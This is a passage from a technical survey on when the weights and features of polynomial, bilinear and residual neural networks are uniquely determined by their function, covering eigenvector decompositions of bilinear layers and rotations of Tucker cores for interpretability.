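Here σ raises every entry to a power r, the activation degree, which may differ between layers. For r = 2, the network is a stack of square-activation layers in which a single matrix replaces the output map D₁ of one layer and the input map W₂ of the next. The function can determine at most the product W₂D₁, so the gauge freedom of the bond between the layers remains. With 2,048 neurons per layer and a bond of 512 dimensions, this product is a 2,048×2,048 matrix of rank at most 512. Such matrices form a set of measure zero among all 2,048×2,048 matrices, so theorems about generic weights of the merged network do not cover a stack with narrow bonds.

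### Counting dimensions

Each hidden neuron's weights can be rescaled in one way without changing the network's function, so the effective number of parameters is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. The functions that an architecture can compute form a curved set in a space of polynomials. Usevich and colleagues show that the architecture is finitely identifiable exactly when this set has as many dimensions as there are effective parameters. If the set has fewer dimensions, the weights can vary continuously in ways other than rescaling without changing the function.

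At almost all weights, the dimension equals the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the polynomial's coefficients with respect to the weights. The rank at random weights is at least as high as at any particular choice, so finding one set of weights where the rank equals the effective number of parameters proves finite identifiability for the whole architecture.

For example, take a network with two inputs, hidden layers of three and two neurons, one output and cubic activations. It has 14 weights, and subtracting one for each of the five hidden neurons leaves nine effective parameters. Its output is a polynomial of degree nine in two variables, which has ten coefficients. Massarenti and Mella (2025) found in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* that the network's functions fill only eight dimensions. This is because the first two weight matrices have nine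 effective parameters but produce two cubic polynomials in two variables, which have only eight coefficients in total. The first layer's neurons can therefore vary without changing what the second layer receives. If the first activation has degree four instead, the two polynomials have ten coefficients, and the whole network reaches nine dimensions.

In 2019 Joe Kileel, Matthew Trager and Joan Bruna conjectured that a high enough activation degree always gives the expected dimension. Bella Finkel and colleagues proved this in 2024, with a threshold that grows as the square of the layer width.

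### From two layers to many

A deep network is not finitely identifiable if two of its consecutive weight matrices are not finitely identifiable on their own, as the cubic example showed. The localisation theorem of Usevich and colleagues is a converse under a slightly stronger condition. Let d(0), …, d(L) be the widths from input to output, and let m(ℓ) be the smallest of d(0), …, d(ℓ). For each hidden layer ℓ, consider the two-layer network with m(ℓ−1) inputs, d(ℓ) hidden neurons, d(ℓ+1) outputs and the same activation degree. If all these two-layer networks are finitely identifiable, so is the deep network.

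The reduced input width m(ℓ−1) accounts for bottlenecks. If a layer has 100 inputs but an earlier layer has only five neurons, all 100 inputs are functions of five numbers and cannot vary independently. The theorem therefore treats the later layer as having at most five inputs.

The proof is by induction on the number of layers. Let q be the vector of polynomials that enters the last activation, so that the output is W_L applied to the powers of q's entries. If the Jacobian of the output with respect to q and W_L has the largest possible rank, the only small changes to q and W_L that preserve the output are those that rescale entries of q and compensate in W_L. The earlier layers must then produce the same q up to rescaling of its entries, and by the induction hypothesis their weights can vary continuously only by rescaling.

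The rank needs to be maximal for only one choice of earlier weights, so Usevich and colleagues choose weights that make q simple enough for the identifiability of a two-layer network to carry over. For instance, the earlier layers could raise separate inputs to a power and pass them on. The number of inputs they can keep separate is at most the number of neurons in the narrowest layer, which would explain the minimum in the theorem. The argument covers only small changes, so it cannot rule out solutions further away.

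For a two-layer network of degree r, Kruskal's condition counts the input weights r times instead of twice. With random weights, it becomes

r ≥ (2d(ℓ) − min(d(ℓ), d(ℓ+1))) / (min(d(ℓ), m(ℓ−1)) − 1).

Quadratic activations are enough for finite identifiability if the widths are all at least two and never increase from the input to the last hidden layer. With a single output, the last activation needs degree three, as it does in a single layer. Finkel and colleagues had conjectured that such architectures have the expected dimension.

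In an encoder-decoder network, the widths shrink to a bottleneck of b neurons and then grow again. The condition holds if each hidden layer of the decoder has at most r(b−1) neurons, which is 18 for b = 10 and quadratic activations. Stronger uniqueness theorems raise this bound to b(b−1)/2, or 45 in the same example. Identifiability is impossible if the layer directly after the bottleneck has more than 55 neurons, which is the limit d(d+1)/2 for square activations with d = 10.

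A network with arbitrary widths of at least two is identifiable if each activation degree is at least 2d − 1, where d is the width of that hidden layer. This threshold is much lower than the earlier quadratic one but still high for a wide network. A layer of 512 neurons would need degree 1,023 to meet it. Massarenti and Mella show that no threshold growing more slowly than the width can guarantee identifiability for all architectures. For example, a network with widths 2, s, 2 and 1 and a high enough second degree is not identifiable whenever the first degree is below (3s−2)/2.

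To include biases, Usevich and colleagues add a constant input and one neuron per hidden layer that passes it on. The enlarged weight matrices contain fixed zeros and ones. Matrices of this form have measure zero among all matrices, so they need their own proof. With biases, degree 2d + 1 is enough for identifiability with any widths, and quadratic activations are still enough when the widths never increase. Hidden layers with a single neuron can also be identifiable.

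### One solution or several

Usevich and colleagues conjecture that the assumptions of their theorem also guarantee global identifiability. Massarenti and Mella have proved this for networks with at least two outputs, widths of at least two before the output, and activation degrees of at least 2d − 1. Each output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activated neurons, so it lies in the space they span. Given the first output, finite identifiability leaves only finitely many candidates for this space, and for almost all weights, the second output lies in only one of them.

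They then recover the neurons from the space, working back to the first layer. Two different sets of d neurons together produce at most 2d distinct powers. At degree 2d − 1 or higher, these powers are linearly independent, so the two sets cannot produce the same next layer. The proof does not cover quadratic activations, because 2d − 1 is at least 3 for any layer with two or more neurons.

If σ is a generic polynomial instead of a single power, the rescaling ambiguity also disappears, because the different powers in σ scale differently. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) reduces uniqueness for such networks to whether σ always turns distinct nonzero polynomials into linearly independent ones. Suppose it does, and suppose two networks compute the same function. Let p₁, p₂, … and q₁, q₂, … be the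 polynomials that enter their last activations. Subtracting one network's output from the other's gives a linear relation between the σ(p)'s and the σ(q)'s, whose terms can cancel only when a p equals a q. The last weight matrices then agree up to the order of the neurons, and the same argument applies to the layer before.

Kohn and colleagues conjectured that generic polynomials of high enough degree have this property. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (Chang and Hendi, 2026) proves a version that suffices for networks without biases. Call a neuron inactive if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero, and redundant if another neuron in the same layer has the same nonzero incoming weights. Let D be the largest width before the output, and let σ be a generic polynomial with σ(0) = 0 and degree at least 10D² − 9D + 4. Then the network's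 function determines the weights, up to the order of the neurons, exactly when no neuron is inactive or redundant. For D = 10, the degree must be at least 914, but the theorem covers every set of weights, and one can check its condition by inspection.

With quadratic activations, inspecting the weights in this way is not enough. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two outputs:

((x₁² + x₂²)², (x₁² − x₂²)²).

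One network that computes this function has the first-layer units x₁² and x₂². Its second layer takes their sum and difference, squares both, and passes the results to the outputs. Another network has the first-layer units (x₁+x₂)² and (x₁−x₂)². Half their sum is x₁² + x₂², and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. Its second layer squares these two polynomials. The first square is already the first output, and the second output follows from

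(x₁² − x₂²)² = (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)².

Reordering and rescaling neurons cannot turn one network into the other, even though all their weight matrices are invertible and every block of two consecutive weight matrices is therefore unique on its own. Each first-layer unit depends on one input in the first network and on both inputs in the second, so someone interpreting these units would give two different accounts of the same function.

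The identity relates three squares, and any two of them generate both outputs. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, shows that exactly three networks compute this function over the complex numbers. The third uses x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, with first-layer units (x₁ + ix₂)² and (x₁ − ix₂)², so only the first two networks can have real weights. Graziani finds similar triples over the complex numbers at any constant width of at least two if two consecutive activations are quadratic. The construction does not work for r-th powers with r ≥ 3 because, by a polynomial version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the combinations of two r-th powers include no other r-th powers.

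Such functions are exceptions in a finitely identifiable architecture. But if we change the first network's weights slightly, the second network still closely approximates the new function. So even when uniqueness holds for almost all weights, a very different network can have nearly the same outputs.

The layer widths may be ambiguous too. Surplus neurons destroy uniqueness, so one would normally remove them before looking for unique features. Usevich and colleagues point out that the resulting network could depend on which neurons one removes. For example, a function computed with hidden widths 4 and 4 might reduce to either an identifiable network with widths 3 and 4 or one with widths 4 and 3.

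### Residual networks

Adding a layer's input to its output makes the weights easier to identify. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable*, study networks of constant width whose layers compute

f_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ f_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ) + f_{ℓ−1}, starting from f₀ = x.

If σ is a generic polynomial of degree five or more, for almost all weights and biases, no other parameters give the same function. Even the order of the neurons is fixed, because the i-th neuron adds its output to the i-th coordinate. The required degree does not depend on the width or depth, and the result also holds without biases.

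The proof compares degrees. Take one neuron in the last layer. Let p be the polynomial that enters its activation and u the coordinate to which it adds its output. If a second network with polynomials p̃ and ũ computes the same function, then

σ(p) + u = σ(p̃) + ũ.

For almost all weights, p has degree R = r^(L−1), where L is the number of layers, and the other three polynomials have degree at most R. A shift of the variable, which the biases can absorb, removes the term of degree r−1 from σ. The argument then has four steps:

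1. The terms of degree rR must agree, so the leading part of p̃ is ω times that of p, for some number ω with ωʳ = 1.
2. If ωp − p̃ were a nonzero polynomial of degree m, then pʳ − p̃ʳ would have degree m + (r−1)R. Nothing could cancel its leading part, because the lower powers in σ contribute degree at most (r−2)R, while u and ũ have degree at most R. Therefore p̃ = ωp.
3. The other powers above the first must also agree, so ωᵏ = 1 for every power k ≥ 2 that occurs in σ. A generic σ of degree five or more still contains a square and a cube after the shift, which forces ω = 1.
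4. Now p̃ = p and ũ = u, so both networks have the same output before the last layer. For almost all weights, the coordinates of this output and the constant 1 are linearly independent, so the last layer's weights and biases agree too. We can then repeat the argument for the layer before.

If σ is a pure power, the function may not determine every sign. For a residual network with quadratic activations and no biases, the function determines each row of the weight matrices only up to sign, since (−a·x)² = (a·x)². Unlike in a network without skip connections, the weights cannot be continuously rescaled without changing the function.

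The activations in this model act directly in the basis of the residual stream, with one neuron per coordinate. In a transformer's feed-forward block, an output map D takes the neurons' activations back to the stream, and there are usually more neurons than coordinates. Each coordinate then receives a weighted sum of many activated neurons, so comparing leading terms no longer isolates a single neuron. With D, we can also reorder the neurons without changing the function, and rescale them if the activations are pure powers. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a transformer's neurons are unique, even if its activations are polynomial. Dahlgren and colleagues leave networks of unequal widths to future work.

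### Singular weights and training

A generic theorem is less useful if training tends to end at the exceptions. The simplest exceptions are networks with inactive or redundant neurons. One can delete an inactive neuron. When the activation is a pure power xʳ, a neuron is redundant if its incoming weights are λ times another's, and one can remove it by adding λʳ times its outgoing weights to the other neuron's.

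An unused layer can make it unclear where a residual network performs a computation. Dahlgren and colleagues consider a network with one input, two layers and weights a and b, which computes

x + (a² + b²)x² + 2a²b²x³ + a⁴b²x⁴.

When b is zero, the function is x + a²x². Exchanging the two weights gives the same function, so we can't tell which layer contains the active neuron.

*Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) relates such weights to the Jacobian. It proves that when the activation function is a pure power of sufficiently high degree, the Jacobian loses rank exactly where a neuron is inactive or redundant. The degree must exceed 9(D(D−1))^(L−1), where D is the largest width after the input and L is the number of weight matrices. For D = 10 and L = 3, this bound is 72,900, so the theorem is far from covering quadratic networks.

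They give two reasons why a loss of rank might matter for training. First, the gradient of the loss is zero along directions in which changing the weights does not change the function to first order, and there are more such directions where the rank is lower. Second, in the Bayesian account given by singular learning theory, which studies models whose parameters are not uniquely determined, learning favours weights with a low local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures effective complexity and equals half the Jacobian's rank in simple cases. Both arguments suggest a bias towards networks with fewer useful neurons, but neither describes an actual training run.

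Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, give a more direct result about equilibria, the points where the gradient of the loss is zero. Suppose a neuron contributes c(a·x)² to the output. If a and c are both zero, the derivatives of the loss with respect to them are also zero, whatever the data. Once the other neurons reach an equilibrium, the whole network is in equilibrium, and gradient descent will not reactivate the neuron. For squared-error loss and polynomial activations with σ(0) = 0, Shahverdi and colleagues prove that networks with such inactive neurons are equilibria for a non-negligible share of possible datasets.

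These equilibria may be saddle points, which the network could escape after a small disturbance. Shahverdi and colleagues do not show that the equilibria are minima. They also prove that single-channel convolutional networks have no comparable tendency, except at weights that give the zero function, so the effect depends on the architecture. Dahlgren and colleagues find true minima for the two-layer residual network with one input. For a randomly drawn target polynomial, there is a positive probability that the closest function the network can compute leaves one of its layers unused.

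Shahverdi and colleagues also proved that inactive neurons often produce singular points, where the set of functions is not smooth. They left open whether all singular points of fully connected networks arise from smaller networks. Graziani shows that they do not. The function that two real networks compute is a singular point because separate sheets of the set cross there, yet every neuron in both networks is active, no two are redundant, and the Jacobian has full rank, eight. The arguments about lost rank and zero weights therefore give no reason to expect training to be drawn to this function, and Graziani does not address whether it is.

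One can examine a trained quadratic network by removing its inactive and redundant neurons and computing the Jacobian's rank at the remaining weights. Full rank rules out a continuous family of equivalent networks nearby, but a network further away could still compute the same function with different features.

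## Eigenvectors as features of a single bilinear layer

Pearce and colleagues study one output at a time and take the eigenvectors of its interaction matrix as features, rather than looking for a unique set of neurons. Computing the eigenvectors from the weights takes seconds and requires no data. But with only one output, the function does not determine the neurons, so the eigenvectors are unique only because the method also requires them to be orthogonal.

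### Writing an output as weighted squares

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a direction u in the output space. For a digit classifier, this could be the score for the digit 3.
2. Add the interaction matrices of the separate outputs, weighted by the entries of u, to get one symmetric matrix Q.
3. Compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of Q and its eigenvectors vᵢ, scaled to length 1.

The output in the direction u is then a weighted sum of squares:

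xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

For instance, the output x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂² from the first worked example has eigenvalues √5 and −√5, and equals

2.24(0.85x₁ + 0.53x₂)² − 2.24(0.53x₁ − 0.85x₂)².

At x = (3, 1), this gives 20, as before. The sum has no cross terms, so we can read each eigenvector's contribution separately. Keeping only the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the best rank-k approximation to Q.

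Squaring makes the sign of an eigenvector arbitrary. If an eigenvector has positive weights on some pixels and negative weights on others, an image that matches either group makes a large contribution, while an image that matches both makes a small one. One eigenvector can therefore respond to two different patterns.

Neuroscientists used the same decomposition earlier. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, developed tools for comparing quadratic functions with the responses of cortical cells. *Frequency response areas in the inferior colliculus* applies the decomposition to neurons that respond to sound, treating each eigenvector as a filter that excites the neuron if its eigenvalue is positive and inhibits the neuron if it is negative. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024)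 extends the method of Pearce and colleagues to convolutional layers, where the eigenvectors are small image filters.

### What orthogonality decides

Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are unit vectors 60° apart. Its interaction matrix is Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.87), this is

Q = (1.25 0.43; 0.43 0.75).

The eigenvectors lie at 30° and 120° to a, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The first points midway between a and b, and the second points along their difference, so neither is a or b. Because of the rotation problem, infinitely many pairs of vectors give the same Q. The eigenvector method selects the only orthogonal pair. If the eigenvalues were equal, orthogonality would not single out a pair.

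A second output can settle the matter. If it is (a·x)² + 2(b·x)², its matrix is Q′ = aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ, whose eigenvectors lie at 45° and 135°. Taking each output separately gives four directions, although the layer uses only two. Jennrich's argument uses both outputs together:

Q′Q⁻¹ = (1 0.58; 0 2),

and the eigenvectors of this matrix are a and b.

Eigenvectors also depend on the inner product, which determines which input directions count as perpendicular. If we measure x₂ in units twice as large, the function stays the same, but the input's dot product with the top eigenvector becomes a different quantity. In the old units, the direction of that quantity moves from 30° to about 51°. Joint diagonalisation would still recover a and b.

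The image classifiers of Pearce and colleagues first map 784 pixels linearly to a 512-dimensional embedding, and the bilinear layer acts on that. Their eigenvectors are orthogonal in the embedding and are projected back to pixels for viewing. But the embedding is a bond, and its gauge freedom includes changes of basis that are not rotations. These change the inner product, so they can change the pictures. Weight decay, which favours small weights, reduces this freedom, because the equivalent choices with the smallest total squared weight differ only by rotations. To get eigenvectors that depend only on the function, one could instead absorb the embedding into the layer's weights and use the ordinary inner product on pixels.

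Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, give a reason why orthogonal directions might be more than a convention. They analyse training with infinitesimally small steps towards a target matrix Q*, using the squared difference between the entries of Q and Q* as the loss. They assume that small initial weights bring Q into line with the singular vectors of Q*. The coefficient cᵢ of each singular direction then follows its own equation,

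dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the target value, and aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two factors of Q already use that direction. No direction interferes with another.

For the target aaᵀ + bbᵀ, however, those directions are the eigenvectors at 30° and 120°. A network would learn them separately even if a and b had generated the data. So the analysis supports treating eigenvectors as units of learning for a single output, but does not show that they are the components of the task. It also leaves out the data distribution, which affects what a real network learns first.

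### Handwritten digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They decomposed the score for each class and found that only a small fraction of its 512 eigenvalues had a noticeable size.

For the digit 5, the largest positive eigenvalue was 0.14 and the most negative was −0.18. The first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret but generally responded to evidence for another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors responded to local edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

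The negative eigenvectors can determine a classification. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed the output for 5 much less than the outputs for 6 and 8.

Without regularisation, the eigenvectors put large weights on outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Test accuracy was 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2% across five noise levels, from none to about three times the size of an average digit. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore have eigenvectors that differ greatly in readability.

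Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that more noise lowers the effective rank, but in their appendix measurements, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduced it. Shifting the training images also raised the rank, because the network then used several eigenvectors to detect the same pattern in different places.

To test consistency, they trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 30 to 1,000. The top eigenvectors of networks of the same size had an average cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, with larger networks generally agreeing more closely. Random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so training finds similar structure each time. But this consistency does not show that the eigenvectors are the right components. In the 60° example, every run that learned Q would return the same direction at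 30°, which has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with both a and b.

In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) repeated the analysis with a nonlinear gate on one factor. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, and none fell below 0.5. With this gate, the sum of squares no longer gives the exact output. They chose the gate's settings partly because these gave the most interpretable eigenvectors.

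Truncation tests how many directions the classifier needs. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept ten eigenvectors per digit in a network of width 300 and lost less than 1% of accuracy. In the later experiments, a handful per digit was also enough, with losses as small as 0.01%. This is good evidence that each score depends mainly on a small subspace of the input. It is weaker evidence about individual eigenvectors, because rewriting the truncated matrix with non-orthogonal vectors from the same subspace would give exactly the same accuracy.

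Some eigenvectors are hard to interpret alone. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expected a negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines to cancel this response. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 had strokes of one slope in its positive part and of another slope in its negative part.

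Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to change the network's answers. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one to an image can activate several. To avoid this, they computed a mask for each eigenvector, chosen so that the mask did not overlap with the other eigenvectors in a selected set. Adding masks for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than adding shuffled versions of the same masks, and made the network answer "3" more often. In a network trained without noise, masks restricted to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images also worked. The researchers could thus use the eigenvectors to find and exploit a weakness without running the network. However, the masks did not look like digits, even when the eigenvectors did.

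In a two-layer classifier, each second-layer eigenvector becomes an output direction for the first layer, and each of these directions has its own first-layer eigenvectors. With width 300, this gives up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit. In the earlier paper, each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative second-layer eigenvalue, so most of these eigenvectors mattered little, but their number still grows exponentially with depth.

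### Recovering a known rule

Readable pictures can be misleading, so it helps to test the method on a network whose rule is known. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a challenge in which a convolutional network had learned a secret rule for labelling MNIST images. The network labelled an image "True" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or the inverse of that picture.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, solved it by studying the activations of 200 neurons, generating images that excited them, and testing possible rules. They found 48 neurons that detected the 1 and 31 that detected its inverse. Their rule matched 96.2% of the network's answers. It uses the dot product s between the image and the target picture minus a uniform grey, and the answer is "False" when s lies between −17,305 and −7,762. We can write the condition for "True"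 as one square compared with a constant:

(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5².

Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the convolutional network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. They decomposed the difference between the "True" and "False" scores and found one large eigenvalue, 0.19, with no other above 0.04 in magnitude. Its eigenvector closely resembled the target picture and was enough to perform the task. The eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues appeared to fit chance patterns in the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation. The network needed biases to learn the threshold.

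The method recovered the rule from the weights with far less work than the original solution. But the rule needs only one squared term, so the test could not reveal a problem with orthogonality, because a matrix λvvᵀ determines the direction v whatever inner product we choose. A rule built from two overlapping pictures would be a harder test.

Decomposing a difference was also important, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on differences between its scores. Adding the same quadratic function to every score changes no prediction, but it can change every eigenvector. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues met a related problem in a one-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. The eigenvectors for the word "swim" mostly reflected grammar common to all verbs until they subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs. Even then, the top positive eigenvector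 combined contexts like "love to" with contexts about putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin "swimsuit".

### Language models

A middle layer of a deeper language model has no labelled outputs to decompose, so Pearce and colleagues took output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a dictionary of directions from recorded activations. The eigenvectors are still computed from the weights, but the choice of which matrix to decompose depends on data.

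Their main example, which they say they cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters. One output feature in the fourth layer activates after words like "not" and promotes words like "good". It depends mostly on products of negation features with features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature has much effect alone, so the layer acts roughly like an AND gate.

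The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. If p and q are the input's components along their eigenvectors, the two terms combine into a product:

0.62p² − 0.66q² = (0.79p + 0.81q)(0.79p − 0.81q).

The two factors point about 46° to either side of the positive eigenvector. Pearce and colleagues found that a sentiment feature by itself activates both eigenvectors about equally, which places it near one of these factors. The eigenvectors are roughly the sum and difference of "negation" and "negative sentiment", so the factors give a simpler description. Their directions are unique without assuming orthogonality.

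The two eigenvectors reproduced the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature was active. Across the output features of this model and two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, most features exceeded 0.75. Large activations therefore seem to depend often on few input directions, though the correlations do not measure whether those directions have a clear meaning. Pearce and colleagues expect the eigenvectors' orthogonality to limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest learning a dictionary directly from the layer's tensor instead.

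The apparent rank also depends on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the output of one layer in the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Only the output directions changed, not the layer's weights.

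## Rotating a Tucker decomposition towards a simple core

Decomposing each output separately gives every output its own eigenvectors. A Tucker decomposition uses one set of input directions for all the outputs, and its core tensor records how those directions combine. If most entries of the core were zero, each output would depend on only a few products of features. But a change of basis can create zeros, so a simple core might reflect the analyst's choice of basis rather than the network.

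### What the tensor determines

If invertible matrices F, G and H change the factor matrices of a Tucker decomposition to AF⁻¹, BG⁻¹ and CH⁻¹, the core compensates by becoming

S′(p,q,r) = Σ F(p,p′) G(q,q′) H(r,r′) S(p′,q′,r′), summed over p′, q′ and r′.

The tensor therefore determines the subspace that the columns of each factor matrix span, but not a basis for it, as *Tensor Decompositions for Signal Processing Applications From Two-way to Multiway Component Analysis* (2014) points out. For a network, the input subspace shows which input directions have no effect on a layer's output. If the layer uses all its input dimensions, the subspace is the whole input space and gives no information about features.

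In a bilinear layer, both input modes receive the same x, so they should share one factor matrix A. If z = Aᵀx holds the feature values, each slice Sᵣ of the core is an interaction matrix that contributes zᵀSᵣz. A change of basis must apply the same matrix F to both input modes, so that Sᵣ becomes FSᵣFᵀ. Using different matrices for the two modes would also preserve the tensor, but the layer would then appear to multiply features from one list by features from another, although it has only one input.

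The higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey suggested for bilinear layers, fixes the basis as follows:

1. For each mode, unfold the tensor into a matrix with one row for each value of that mode's index.
2. Use the left singular vectors of this matrix as the columns of the mode's factor matrix.
3. Multiply the tensor by the transposed factor matrices to get the core.

In this core, any two slices along the same mode are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. The sizes of the slices are the singular values, in decreasing order. *Smooth tensor decomposition with application to ambulatory blood pressure monitoring data* (2025) fixes its factors in this way and notes that the singular values must be distinct. If two are equal, we can rotate their directions together by any angle and still satisfy the conditions.

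For a symmetrised bilinear layer, the two input modes have the same unfolding up to the order of its columns, so they automatically get the same directions. These are the eigenvectors of the sum of the squared interaction matrices. Take the earlier layer with outputs (a·x)² + (b·x)² and (a·x)² + 2(b·x)², where a and b are 60° apart. The sum is

Q² + Q′² = (4.75 3.46; 3.46 3.75),

whose eigenvectors lie at 41° and 131° to a. Separate decompositions put the top eigenvectors at 30° and 45°, so the new basis is a compromise between the outputs. It still contains neither a nor b, because orthogonal vectors can't be 60° apart.

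### Choosing the simplest rotation

Psychologists had another remedy for the rotation problem. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone proposed rotating the factors until each had large weights on only a few tests, which Thurstone called simple structure. Later researchers turned this idea into formulas. Let λ(i,l) be the entries of a factor matrix with m rows after a rotation. The orthomax method, as described by Kiers (1997), in *Three-Mode Orthomax Rotation*, chooses the rotation that maximises

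Σₗ [ Σᵢ λ(i,l)⁴ − (γ/m)(Σᵢ λ(i,l)²)² ].

Setting γ = 0 gives the quartimax criterion, and γ = 1 gives varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958. A rotation doesn't change the sum of squares in a row, but the sum of fourth powers is larger when a few entries are much larger than the rest. The row (0.71, 0.71) contributes about 0.5, while (1, 0) contributes 1. Quartimax tends to put large weights for every test on one general factor, and varimax counteracts this through the second term in the formula.

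Kiers applied the same idea to the core. He summed an orthomax criterion over the core's three directions and rotated one mode at a time until the sum stopped increasing. One example used ten measurements of water quality at six stations along the French river Méaudret on four occasions. Before rotation, nine of the 27 core entries had absolute values between 0.2 and 0.5, which made them hard to interpret or ignore. After a varimax rotation, only two were in that range, while five were larger and 20 were smaller. One of the large entries linked temperature to the contrast between summer and winter at all the stations.

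Rotating the factor matrices to simple structure instead left nine core entries above 0.5. In a network, simple factors would mean that each feature depends on few inputs, and a simple core would mean that few features interact. A single basis may not achieve both. *Joint Orthomax Rotation of the Core and Component Matrices* (Kiers, 1998) later combined the two aims in one criterion, but the analyst still has to choose their relative importance.

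Rotating a core towards the diagonal form of a CP decomposition can make it less simple if it already has a different simple structure. Kiers constructed a core with four nonzero entries, and rotating it as close as possible to the CP pattern gave it eight. The varimax method left the four entries unchanged.

### Sparse cores with unique factors

Some cores between the CP and Tucker formats have unique factors even if we allow all invertible changes of basis. Kiers, ten Berge and Rocci (1997), in *Uniqueness of Three-Mode Factor Models with Sparse Cores*, proved this for a family of 3×3×3 cores. In these cores, the three entries with equal indices are free, the 18 entries with exactly two equal indices are zero, and each of the six entries with three different indices may be free or zero. The factors are unique up to order and scaling if the three factor matrices have linearly independent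 columns, all free entries are nonzero, and the entries do not satisfy one exceptional equation.

The theorem is not about networks, but it covers a bilinear layer that computes

y₁ = z₁² + 2c·z₂z₃, y₂ = z₂² + 2c·z₁z₃, y₃ = z₃² + 2c·z₁z₂

and sends the y's to the outputs through linearly independent output vectors. Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are linearly independent combinations of the inputs. The exceptional equation becomes (1 + 2c³)³ = 27c⁶, which holds only for c = 1 and c = −½. For every other c, no other three features give a core with the same pattern of zeros. The features are unique even though they interact, which a CP decomposition doesn't allow.

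Kiers and colleagues tried such cores on a 3×3×3 summary of people's ratings of television shows. The CP pattern, with three nonzero entries, explained 93.8% of the total sum of squares. Adding two entries, each with three different indices, raised this to almost 99%. One of the new entries linked humour to sensitive shows for one type of viewer.

Adding two entries with repeated indices left the fit at 93.8%, because a change of basis can remove those entries. The larger model was equivalent to a CP decomposition and had no unique basis.

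### How many zeros a change of basis can create

For a 10×10×10 core, three invertible 10×10 matrices have 300 entries. Two of these are redundant, because we can move a scale factor from one mode to another without changing anything, which leaves 298 free parameters for 1,000 core entries. Another 28 only rescale entries and cannot create zeros. Each zero we impose uses up at least one of the remaining 270 parameters, so in almost all 10×10×10 cores, no change of basis can create more than 270 zeros. The same argument gives these limits for other cases:

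| Core | Distinct entries | Most zeros from invertible matrices | Most zeros from rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3×3 | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| 10×10×10 | 1,000 | 270 | 135 |
| Bilinear layer with 10 features and 10 output directions | 550 | 180 | 90 |

The bilinear layer has less freedom because both of its input modes must be rotated in the same way. Finding 500 zeros among the 550 distinct entries of this layer's core would be strong evidence of structure in the weights, but finding 90 would be no evidence, since a rotation might create that many in a random core.

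Rotation alone can make most entries of a small core zero. Kiers and colleagues report a proof that at least 16 entries of a 3×3×3 core can be made zero under mild assumptions, and they reached 18 in examples. In *A Case of Extreme Simplicity of the Core Matrix*, Murakami, ten Berge and Kiers (1998) showed that an even larger share can be zero when one mode's size is one less than the product of the other two. For example, a 5×3×2 core unfolds into a 5×6 matrix. After suitable rotations of the two smaller modes, an invertible matrix applied to the largest mode brings this close to an identity matrix, with 24 of the 30 entries zero. Murakami and colleagues call this simplicity "merely an artifact" and recommend it as a baseline for judging other solutions.

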